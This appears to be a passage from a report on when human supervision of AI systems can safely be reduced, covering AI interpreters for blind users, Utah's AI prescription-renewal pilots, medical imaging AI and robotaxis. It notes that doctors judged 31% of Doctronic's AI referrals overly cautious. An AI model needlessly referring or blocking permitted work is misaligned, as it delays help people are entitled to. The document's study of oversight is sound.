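*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends dealing with a heavy tail in self-driving cars partly by making the system better at recognising when something is unfamiliar. Similarly, an AI interpreter that asked for another view whenever it couldn't read a label properly would avoid many wrong answers without a separate fix for each kind of label damage. But Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The developer would therefore have to measure how often the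 AI asks for help when it should, but is least likely to have recorded the unfamiliar cases most needed for that test.

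## The argument from an evaluation set to less supervision

A failure rate estimated during a supervised phase describes sessions in which somebody was watching. A developer who wants to stop watching is making a claim about different sessions, and the argument for it needs six premises:

1. The evaluation set covers the tasks, users and conditions of the planned release.
2. The developer tested the same system that users will get.
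3. Users will behave in the same way without a supervisor.
4. The labels capture the harms that matter.
5. The residual failure rate is acceptable compared with what users would really do otherwise.
6. Somebody will notice the failures that happen after the release.

If all six premises are true, the developer can reasonably remove the supervisor for those tasks. Premises 1 to 4 justify applying the measured rate to the release, and premise 5 is that the rate is good enough. Premise 6 limits the damage if one of the others is false.

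A developer who is 90% sure of each premise should be only about 53% sure that all six are true (0.9⁶), if the premises are independent. They probably aren't, and some could be slightly false without much harm. Still, people who approve the premises one at a time in a meeting can easily end up more confident than they should be.

### Coverage and the intended scope

The recordings contain only tasks the programme allowed. Aira's rules excluded prescriptions, bank letters and street crossings, so an evaluation set built from its calls can't support a release for any of those tasks.

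The developer can respond by not releasing the system for those tasks. Narrowing the intended scope in this way can rescue the coverage premise, and sometimes the premise about acceptable failure too. Suppose a developer wants a residual failure rate below 1.5%, and the supervised phase gave these invented results:

| Task | Sessions | Failures without a supervisor | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food labels | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
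| Appliance dials | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Getting around a building | 1,500 | 90 | 6% |
| Medicine boxes | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| All tasks | 10,000 | 230 | 2.3% |

A release for all the tasks would miss the target. A release for only food labels and dials would meet it, with 100 failures in 8,000 sessions, or 1.25%. But if the developer excludes the other two tasks only by printing a warning, and half of the sessions for those tasks happen anyway, they would add 65 failures in 1,000 sessions and raise the overall rate to 1.8%.

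There is good reason to expect this, because participants in the camera study checked medicines with the app against the researchers' instructions, and screen readers couldn't read out the safety notice in ChatGPT's video mode. A developer should therefore count forbidden sessions in the rate, unless it has shown that the system declines them. The evaluation set can test this with requests that the system should refuse while offering human help. Even a correct refusal has a drawback, because someone with a headache and two similar boxes of tablets still has to choose one.

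If the developer picks the scope after seeing the results, for example by testing 20 tasks and releasing the system for the best eight, some of those eight will have scored well by luck. The developer needs to measure the failure rate again on new sessions before quoting a figure for the narrower release.

### The tested system included the interpreter

In a supervised phase, users get an AI and an interpreter together. Aira treats the AI session as finished once the interpreter takes over, so the recordings rarely show what the AI does after someone catches a serious mistake. Without an interpreter, the conversation continues. If the AI mistakes a bag of icing sugar for flour and the user then asks how much to put in a sauce, the next answer will build on the mistake.

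The AI changes as well. A developer may replace the model a few weeks before the release, or run it on older phones with worse cameras than the testers had. Answers may also arrive later when a million people use the service at once, so a user may get the correct bus number too late to use it.

It is more practical to match the amount of retesting to the size of the change than to discard all the earlier evidence after every update, which would make it impossible to release anything. For a new voice, running the frozen evaluation set again is probably enough. For a new model, the developer could bring supervisors back for a random share of sessions until it has a fresh estimate of the failure rate. Replaying recordings alone wouldn't be enough, because the people in them can't respond to the new model's instructions.

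### What users do when nobody is watching

Users might check answers more carefully without an interpreter. Someone who knows an interpreter is listening has little reason to shake a can or ask a second time. If users do check more when alone, fewer wrong answers would do harm than the reviewers predicted.

But users may also bring different tasks when supervision is reduced. More than half of the people in Garg's survey said they would mostly or always use AI alone when privacy mattered most. Suppose the share of sessions involving private documents rises from 2% to 20%, and the AI fails in 10% of those sessions and 2% of all others. The overall failure rate would rise from about 2.2% to 3.6%, even though the AI had not changed.

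The developer could partly test this premise before the release. With the testers' agreement, it could tell a random half of them that no interpreter will watch their calls about food labels. Reviewers would go through the recordings the next day and compare the two halves to see whether people check more or less when they are alone.

Participants in the test would still know that a stranger would see the recording, so they would probably keep their bank letters out of it. A few weeks of calls also can't show whether people grow careless after a year of mostly correct answers. The developer can find that out only after the release, which is a reason to start with a small number of users and with tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

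### Harms that don't appear in a session

A reviewer labels one session at a time, but some harms develop over months. For example, a blind cook might put rubber bands round her tins to tell them apart. If she stops because the app reads the tins for her, a flat battery will leave her worse off than before she had the app. The app might still have answered correctly in every recorded session.

Users could also lose access to human help, which labeling individual errors, such as a misread carton, can't capture. If most people switch to a cheap AI, a company may no longer be able to afford as many interpreters, and a user with a hard question may wait longer or pay more.

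The developer can defend a narrower premise, that the labels capture the harms that follow from a particular answer. It would then need other evidence about the slower harms, which it could get, for example, by asking the same users every six months what they would do if the service stopped.

Even for single answers, one failure rate doesn't show how severe the failures are. SMARTmania points out that confusing the shade of a jacket at worst ruins an outfit, whereas overlooking a step can hurt someone. A hundred failures might be 100 wrong shades, or 95 wrong shades and five missed steps. The developer should report a separate rate for each level of severity, even though the rate for the most severe failures will be much less precise.

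### Acceptable compared with what?

Supervision looks safer when failure rates are compared per session, but that comparison leaves out how people manage when they can't get help. Suppose a woman wants to check ten food labels a week and can afford three supervised calls, which give a harmful wrong answer 0.5% of the time. An unsupervised AI would give a harmful wrong answer 2% of the time, but she could afford to use it for all ten labels.

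The comparison depends on what she does about the other seven labels. She might guess from the feel and smell of the food and be wrong 10% of the time, or ask a neighbour who is wrong 1% of the time.

| | Failures a year if she otherwise guesses | Failures a year if she otherwise asks a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Three supervised calls a week | 37 | 4 |
| Unsupervised AI for all ten labels | 10 | 10 |

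The same system would prevent almost three-quarters of the failures for a woman who otherwise guesses, but more than double them for a woman who otherwise asks a careful neighbour. An average over both women would not describe either one's situation. Asking the neighbour also has drawbacks that don't count as failures, such as having to wait until she comes home and letting her see what is in the cupboard.

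The developer can ask users what they do now, but it should also ask what they avoid. Someone who never buys unfamiliar food because she can't read the packet has no failures at present. With the AI, she may have a few failures but eat much better.

This still leaves the question of who decides. Developers have some good reasons to be cautious. They choose a default for everyone, including people who have never heard of an AI inventing things, and the user often can't see the error. According to Aira's chief executive, Troy Otillio, Google also applies general safety policies across its products. The risk to users is real even if a company is protecting itself from lawsuits as much as it is protecting them.

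Many disabled people object to others making such decisions for them. In a 1972 essay about people with intellectual disabilities, Robert Perske argued for "the dignity of risk", saying that well-meant overprotection can demean people. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) lists the freedom to make one's own choices among its general principles, although it binds governments rather than companies. Jonathan Mosen similarly complained that Aira's ban on outdoor navigation could seem patronising.

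Mosen's argument works best where the user has an independent way to catch the mistake. A cane user can find the kerb even if the AI doesn't mention it, but has no comparable way to catch a wrong date on a carton. Developers have been strict about street crossings, where blind people have long-established skills, and relaxed about reading dates, where they have fewer ways to check. The strictness is still defensible for crossings, because a car may leave no time to correct a mistake.

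To exercise a right to take risks, users also need some idea of how large the risks are. A user learns almost nothing from a notice that the AI "can make mistakes". If the developer said that the AI misreads one food label in 100 and one medicine box in 12, she could decide to use it to read soup labels and call the pharmacist about tablets. So a developer who appeals to users' freedom to justify removing supervisors should publish failure rates for each task.

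She can't make that choice for other people. The friend in the curry sauce example, who may be allergic to nuts, never agreed to rely on an AI. That justifies stricter limits for allergens than for clothes, but it doesn't justify strict limits on every task a blind adult might attempt.

### Losing the best source of new cases

The premise that somebody will notice later failures is the hardest to defend, because removing the supervisor takes away much of the evidence for it. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, supervisors and users together flagged 240 errors, and users reported 90 of them. Without supervisors, the developer would have heard about only those 90.

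| | Flagged by supervisors or users | Reported by users |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 120 | 60 |
| Plausible errors | 120 | 30 |
| Total | 240 | 90 |

The number of known errors would fall by more than 60% with no change in the AI. Reports of plausible errors, which users are least likely to notice on their own, would fall by 75%. A manager who looked only at the totals might conclude that the release had gone very well.

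The evaluation set would suffer too. Without takeovers, the new cases would come disproportionately from obvious errors and from people who like to complain.

The best solution is probably to keep supervisors on a small random share of sessions. If a service with a million sessions a month supervised 2% of them, it would cover 20,000 a month, twice as many as the entire supervised phase in the example. At ten minutes a session, this would take about 3,300 hours a month, or roughly 25 people working full time. That is expensive, but a company with a million sessions a month can probably afford it.

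Users would have to agree to this, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The developer could add staged documents to cover the private material. It could also ask users who call a human interpreter whether they tried the AI first and, if they did, record the AI's output.

### Writing the argument down

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The developer should also write down what would show that a claim was wrong, and what it would do then. A shortened safety case for removing interpreters from sessions about food labels might look like this:

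| Premise | Evidence | What would bring the interpreters back |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Recorded and staged labels from every country in the release | More than 5% of later sessions involve a kind of label missing from the set |
| Same system | The released version's results on the frozen set | A new model, until a supervised sample confirms the rate |
| Same behaviour | A trial in which half of the users had no interpreter | Users ask about medicines much more often than in the trial |
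| Harms | Severity ratings from blind reviewers | Complaints about a harm with no category |
| Acceptable rate | Failure rates by task, and a survey of what users do now | The upper end of the estimate rises above the agreed limit |
| Failures noticed | Supervisors on 2% of sessions | Supervisors miss too many recorded errors mixed into their shifts |

The last column is the most useful part because it commits the developer before anyone knows the results. Without it, the developer can explain away each disappointing figure. The developer should also write down the limit on the failure rate before reviewers finish counting.

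A safety case can also be an empty formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the accident, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document largely as paperwork. A developer that has already announced a release date has a similar reason to look only for supporting evidence. It would help to pay someone outside the team, and preferably some blind users, to attack the argument before the company accepts it.

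### Guided Vision

Google released Guided Vision in Gemini Live on 1 October 2026, less than a year and a half after Aira's trial began. According to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), it is meant for tasks such as reading nutrition labels, appliance dials and menus, finding nearby objects, matching colours and patterns, and describing unfamiliar rooms. Guided Vision also tells the user how to move the phone if something is out of the frame.

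Aira's interpretation work on tens of thousands of hours of data went into training the model, more than 1,000 Aira testers tried it, and Aira specialists helped set and assess the safety guardrails. These numbers reflect a lot of work by the companies, but they don't measure how often the system fails. Training data can't serve as a test, and even if none of 1,000 testers had met a grave error, such an error could still affect up to about three users in 1,000.

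ETV Bharat notes that Google gave no accuracy figures with the announcement. Other press reports of the launch don't mention a failure rate, takeover rate or release criterion either. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes the company's general procedure, in which experts review each AI launch and the company judges whether its guardrails reduce the risks enough. It is therefore unclear whether, or how much, Aira's takeovers influenced the decision to launch. Google may have relied on them, on its own tests, or on a judgement that a feature with a clear warning was better than no feature.

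The published facts allow a partial test of the argument. On coverage, Guided Vision's indoor tasks resemble those Aira's testers did, but its users are more varied. Aira's programme admitted only people in the US, whereas anyone can turn on Guided Vision wherever Gemini Live is available. Google did work with blind people in several other countries on the descriptions, camera instructions and answers. According to SMARTmania, this work was meant to make them sound natural and easy to understand. That is useful, but it is different from checking that a Japanese date is right.

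The intended scope is narrower than the trial's in at least one respect. Danielsen reported in 2025 that early uses of the AI interpreter included navigating airports and hotels. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, relays advice not to rely on Guided Vision for navigation or obstacle detection, or as a replacement for a white cane. If the trial showed that the AI was worse at these tasks, excluding them was a sensible way to keep the argument for less supervision sound, but none of the reports gives that reason.

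The boundary is hard to apply. Describing an unfamiliar room is within the scope, and someone who asks for the layout of a hotel room is presumably about to walk across it. If the AI mentions the bed and the desk but leaves out an open suitcase on the floor, a reviewer could call the omission an incomplete description or a failure to detect an obstacle. Counting it as a failure to detect an obstacle would be fairer to users, because Google invites them to ask for these descriptions.

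Digital Trends gives reading an expiry date as an example of a follow-up question. A user can therefore also ask Guided Vision for the date on a creased milk carton, and no interpreter will be there to correct the answer.

The system may also have changed since the testers used it. In December 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* announced that a new model was already available in the Gemini app. Guided Vision is a mode of Gemini Live in that app, so it presumably runs on the new model now, about two months after its release. The new model may well be better. Google refers readers to a model card, a document about the model's testing and limits, but tests of a general voice model can't replace tests in which blind people use it to read labels.

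Google's privacy settings affect whether anyone will notice failures. SMARTmania reports that Google uses video and audio from these conversations to improve its services only if the user allows it. It does use transcripts, and human reviewers may read some of them. The transcript of the milk conversation would contain a clear question and a confident answer, with no sign of a mistake, because the crease would be visible only in the video.

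The default is right for people who point the camera at medical letters, so Google shouldn't start keeping everyone's video. It could ask a random sample of users for permission to review a few sessions, and pay them. Aira's testers are another source of failure cases because they still try newer versions, but they have much more practice than new Guided Vision users.

### Speaking without a question

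Aira's newer prototype speaks without waiting for a question, using a feature called proactive video. Google says Aira is testing the prototype with trusted testers "alongside its human team". The feature is a preview for developers, and Infobae reports that Google has not said whether it will reach the general Gemini app. The companies have therefore not claimed that the prototype can work without supervisors.

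According to Infobae, Aira's chief technology officer, Vinu Somayaji, said that speaking at the right moment is one of the hardest problems in live AI, and that Gemini 4 Live gets this right. As evidence, Google says the model beats the reported scores of comparable systems on two public benchmarks. OmniInteract tests question answering about streaming video, and ProactiveVideoQA tests whether a model can find the moment that an instruction describes.

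A leading score does not show that a system is ready to work alone. The new model's predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live, missed nearly all the required moments in the *Omni-Life* videos, so a model could be several times better and still miss most of them. Anyone arguing for removing the supervisor would need to show how often the new model misses something that matters to a blind person.

Proactive video also makes the premise about users' behaviour harder to defend. A user who has heard the prototype point out things on the floor ten times may start to assume that silence means the floor is clear. They would then be relying on the prototype to detect obstacles, despite the warning, without having asked a forbidden question. To test this, a developer would have to observe people walking, with someone beside them to prevent a fall.

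Aira's own reasons for keeping interpreters are mostly practical. The company considers some tasks, such as counting the remaining stairs, too difficult for AI. Semafor quotes Everette Bacon, Aira's chief of blindness initiatives, as saying that interpreters can use AI themselves when a caller asks about something unfamiliar. Lynette Frison, who led the testers, sees Guided Vision as another tool alongside human assistants. She thinks AI is enough for a quick task that doesn't require talking to a person, and that this gives blind people more independence.

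Aira sells its interpreters' time, so it has a commercial reason to say that people still need interpreters. But it also has trouble hiring them, and AI is cheaper, which gives it a reason to say the opposite. Keeping the human service makes an unsupervised AI easier to justify, because a user who doubts an answer can call an interpreter. Those calls could also supply new cases for the evaluation set, provided someone records what the AI told the user before the call.

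## Rules for removing the human check in medicine and driving

Companies and regulators in medicine and driving have sometimes written down in advance when a human may stop checking an AI system's work. One of the most detailed public examples comes from Utah, where Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases with less and less review by doctors.

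### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity, then uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and the dose from the photo and compares them with Surescripts, an electronic network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

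If Doctronic's AI misread 100mg as 200mg, comparing its reading with the Surescripts record would probably reveal the mistake. Blind people using a camera app are at risk from the same kind of error because they have only the app's answer.

According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not allow an AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules for a pilot program, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

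### Three phases

In the first phase, a doctor reviews every decision before a prescription goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. In the third, doctors review only a monthly sample.

Some press reports describe a stricter rule than the one in the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement counts the first 250 patients across all medications, and Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same total. The drug list has at least nine classes, so the press version would require at least 2,250 reviews.

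Utah has since approved other pilots with similar phases. Legion's AI renews psychiatric medicines under terms published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes eight acne creams and gels without an earlier prescription from a doctor.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
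|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | No figure reported |

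Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often the AI approves a renewal, how often doctors agree with it and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. But it sets no pass marks for these measures. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second can begin. So 250 reviews alone aren't enough, but officials still have to decide what counts as consistent.

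### What 250 clean reviews would establish

Suppose doctors reviewed 250 decisions and found no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. If the AI then handled 100,000 renewals a year, up to 1,200 of them could be wrong.

Even the 1.2% limit is too low, because it counts all 250 decisions as renewals. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. At that rate, only 180 of the 250 decisions would be renewals, and the limit for wrongful renewals would be 3/180, or 1.7%. If the reviewing doctors noticed only 80% of wrongful renewals, the limit would be about 2.1%.

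The limit is much weaker for any particular drug. The list has about 190 drugs, so if each of the 250 patients renews one, the average is 1.3 patients per drug. The list includes apixaban, a blood thinner for which a missed interaction could cause serious bleeding. If ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners and doctors found no errors, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. The press version of the rule would have partly solved this problem, because 250 clean reviews in each class would give each class its own limit of 1.2%.

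The second phase would bring the total to 1,250 reviews, and if all were clean, the overall limit would fall to 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says instead that the company will sample 10% of cases in this phase. Reviewing about 100 of the 1,000 patients would give a total of 350 reviews and a limit of 0.86%. The article may reflect a change to the plan, which the director of the Office can amend in writing, or it may be mistaken.

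The monthly samples in the third phase are better at measuring common errors than at finding rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are wrong. A random 5% sample would contain none of the ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time. Over a year, reviewers would learn a good deal about the average error rate, but they would never contact most patients with a wrong renewal.

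### What the reviews found

Over the first five months, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result. They disagreed more often with the AI's decisions to pass a case to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors considered 31% of these decisions overly cautious.

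The published results also give a higher figure of 97%, which is the share of renewals that at least one doctor thought appropriate. A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and the figure counts every disagreement between them in the AI's favour. Of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor accepted 91 and the second accepted about six of the other nine. The results don't report a second review of the 91. If second doctors are as strict as first doctors and would question nine of the 100, they would have questioned about six of those 91, leaving about 85 that both doctors accepted.

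The doctors also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides that state officials prepared for the medical board (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). This helps interpret the 91%, because some questions have no single right answer. But it doesn't show that the AI's mistakes are as harmless as a doctor's, because a disagreement counts the same whether the doctor wants a newer cholesterol test or spots a dangerous interaction.

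Doctronic partly dealt with this by rating each disagreement on a published scale of medical risk. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the ratings ran from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The Office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

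The more worrying limitation is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked whether a patient had become pregnant, it and the doctor could both approve an unsuitable drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discussed whether to require access to each patient's health record, and the state's slides later listed better use of health records among the changes to the pilot. A sighted person reviewing an AI interpreter's calls has a similar problem because they see only what the user's camera recorded.

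Doctronic's experience also shows why evidence from one task may not apply to another. Its proposal to Utah cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. On renewals in the pilot, the agreement rate was 91%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the study's figure would have been too high as a forecast for the pilot.

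### Choosing a pass mark

Legion's terms are clearer than Doctronic's because they include numbers. Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests to exceed 98% agreement, and at most nine in the next 1,000 to exceed 99%.

The second test is much harder to pass than the first. An AI whose true rate of agreement with doctors is 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test by luck and almost no chance of passing the second. An AI with a true rate of 99% would pass the first test 89% of the time but the second only 46% of the time. Most of the protection therefore comes from the second test, which takes place after the AI has started sending prescriptions by itself.

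A high pass mark can also pressure reviewers to agree with the AI. If Legion's doctors disagree with each other as often as Doctronic's seem to, an AI could hardly reach 98% agreement unless the reviewers deferred to it. Psychiatric renewals may be more clear-cut, because Legion's AI must pass patients to a human if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Still, a better rule might set a strict limit on dangerous disagreements and a looser one on differences of opinion.

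### Who judged Doctronic, and who objected

Doctronic's own doctors carried out the reviews behind the five-month results. The company had an interest in their agreeing with the AI, but they still questioned 9% of the renewals and called many of the AI's referrals unnecessary. The Office has since started an independent evaluation.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that the state had not consulted it and warned that patients who renew medicines without a proper assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A doctor who reviews one renewal at a time could miss this, since each renewal may look reasonable. However, the agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before they must see a clinician.

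The Division of Professional Licensing refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would come next, and on that the Division promised only that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety. The Division also invited the board to look at the data, and the Office later set up a joint working group with the board.

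The American College of Physicians (2026) shared the concern, and in June it urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, was more positive in her commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. But according to TechTarget, she found the company's accountability for injuries unclear and warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product significantly after it has passed the toughest scrutiny.

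Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. It isn't clear whether the company had too few patients to advance to the next phase or the state was not yet satisfied. By November 2026, Utah had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay, though the state's slides mention only one removal.

Officials seem to have learned from the dispute. Nolla met the medical board before its pilot began, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee reviews of its prescriptions. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new programme includes outside evaluators. Two other companies approved in October, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval before they can reduce human oversight. August AI will refill existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does, and Expect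 Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Two European systems take over only part of a specialist's work. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photos of skin lesions for hospitals in England. In early use, a dermatologist rechecked lesions that DERM had classed as harmless. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on new technology, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collected more evidence. One gap in the evidence was how well DERM works on black and brown skin.

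If a hospital drops the second look, it loses its quickest way to find a melanoma that DERM has missed. But a patient whose melanoma grows will probably return, and the hospital can trace the case back to the original photo. An assistive app rarely has such a record. If a blind person gets food poisoning from old milk, they may never connect it with what the app told them.

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on chest X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received European certification in 2022. Oxipit introduces it to a hospital in stages. The system first runs on old X-rays, then reports on new ones while people check its reports, and finally reports alone. This lets each hospital test the system on its own patients and equipment.

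Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested an AI system on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. The system correctly held back 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays for a radiologist. It would have signed off 130 X-rays without one, and ten of those, about one in 13, were abnormal. Only one of the ten abnormalities was critical, and the original radiologists' reports had missed a far larger share of all abnormalities than the system did. A developer who wants to remove the human check should report both the share of abnormal X-rays held back and the share of signed-off X-rays that were abnormal, because the second describes the patients whose X-rays no radiologist would see.

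### Tesla

In driving, the human check is usually a person who can brake or steer. Tesla sells driver-assistance software that requires the driver to keep watching the road. In June 2025, the company started a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026, it began offering some rides without that employee.

Tesla does not appear to have published a failure rate that it had to reach before removing the employee. It publishes how many miles its customers drive between collisions with the software on, but those customers prevent some of the collisions the software would have caused. The figures therefore measure the software and the driver together, much as results from a supervised phase measure an AI and an interpreter together. Tesla has also asked regulators to keep its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential,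 which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was at fault.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has found serious problems with relying on drivers to supervise driving software. In April 2024 it closed an investigation of Autopilot, an older Tesla system, after linking foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do and that Tesla had not done enough to keep them attentive. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Tesla's newer software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Opening an investigation is not a finding of fault, but drivers were supposed to catch these failures.

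### The mileage problem

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car was no worse would take 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

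Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 400 years. The 95% margin is about 1.96/√*k* of the estimate, where *k* is the number of deaths, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

The calculation was about deaths, but companies can learn about more common events much sooner. By late 2025 Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had published crash data from more than 100 million miles without a driver. That is enough to compare injury crashes, but short of the 275 million miles in the calculation about deaths. The comparison is possible only because police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades. Nobody has similar records of how often blind people misjudge an expiry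 date without an AI.

### When the model changes

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals overly cautious. This could shorten the wait for some patients, but the AI would then approve cases it had previously passed to a doctor. The earlier 91% is weak evidence about those cases. The agreement sets its review phases by the number of patients since the start of the pilot, and it has no rule that restarts the count after such a change.

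The maker of an approved medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA to make a significant change. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission for certain changes in advance. The plan must describe the changes, explain how the company will test each one and what result it must achieve, and assess the risks. A change outside the plan may still need a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

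A developer of an AI interpreter could write a similar plan. It might allow retraining the model to read creased labels if the new version fails no more often than the old one on any kind of label in a fresh test of 2,000 sessions. Switching to another company's model would fall outside the plan, and human interpreters would have to return for a sample of calls.

### Bringing supervision back

California's suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits shows how a regulator can restore human supervision. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering rides to the public. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month the department suspended Cruise's permits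 to operate without a driver, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

This arrangement gave the department a middle option between doing nothing and banning the cars. But it depended on officials learning what had happened, and the department said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. A rule for restoring supervision therefore works better if someone other than the company can see the evidence.

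Utah's powers over Doctronic are broad but less specific. The Office can change the pilot's safeguards or end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement sets no failure rate at which doctors must resume reviewing every renewal. The company must report only the injuries it learns of, so if a patient falls ill and goes to a local hospital, the case might never be recorded.

### Comparing the cases

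| System | Human check at first | Condition for reducing it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Doctor approves every renewal | 250 patients and "consistent safety" | Company doctors, with state oversight and a later independent evaluation |
| Legion | Doctor approves every renewal | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests | Licensed doctors, who report through the company to the state |
| DERM | Dermatologist rechecks lesions classed as harmless | Conditional use while hospitals collect evidence | NICE and the hospitals |
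| ChestLink | People check its reports | Results from the hospital's own old and new X-rays | Oxipit and the hospital |
| Tesla | Driver, then an employee in the car | No published threshold | Tesla, with regulators investigating afterwards |

Developers of assistive systems could copy several of these features. Legion's numerical pass marks are easy to adapt. Developers could also follow Nolla's example and let an organisation of blind people choose who oversees the reviews. They could adapt Doctronic's use of Surescripts by checking the system's interpretation of a camera image against an independent record. For example, an app could scan a food packet's barcode and look up the ingredients, though an ordinary barcode doesn't contain the expiry date.

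Letting the AI work alone only on cases it is confident about, as ChestLink does, is also attractive. An AI interpreter could read a sharp, flat label on its own and call a human for a creased one. The developer would first have to measure how often the AI's confident answers are wrong, as Plesner and colleagues did for X-rays.

Other features don't carry over well. A prescription can wait an hour for a doctor's approval, but someone holding a milk carton over a bowl of cereal wants an answer now. Checking afterwards is also less useful, because by the next day the user has drunk the milk, whereas a doctor who finds a wrong renewal the next day can phone the patient before they have taken many pills.

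After Doctronic's doctor stops checking each renewal, pharmacists can still see that an AI issued it and send it to a doctor if something looks wrong. A blind person alone in a kitchen has nobody to do this. But a blind person has no reason to deceive the AI, whereas Doctronic has to guard against people who want drugs they shouldn't have. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses, although the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

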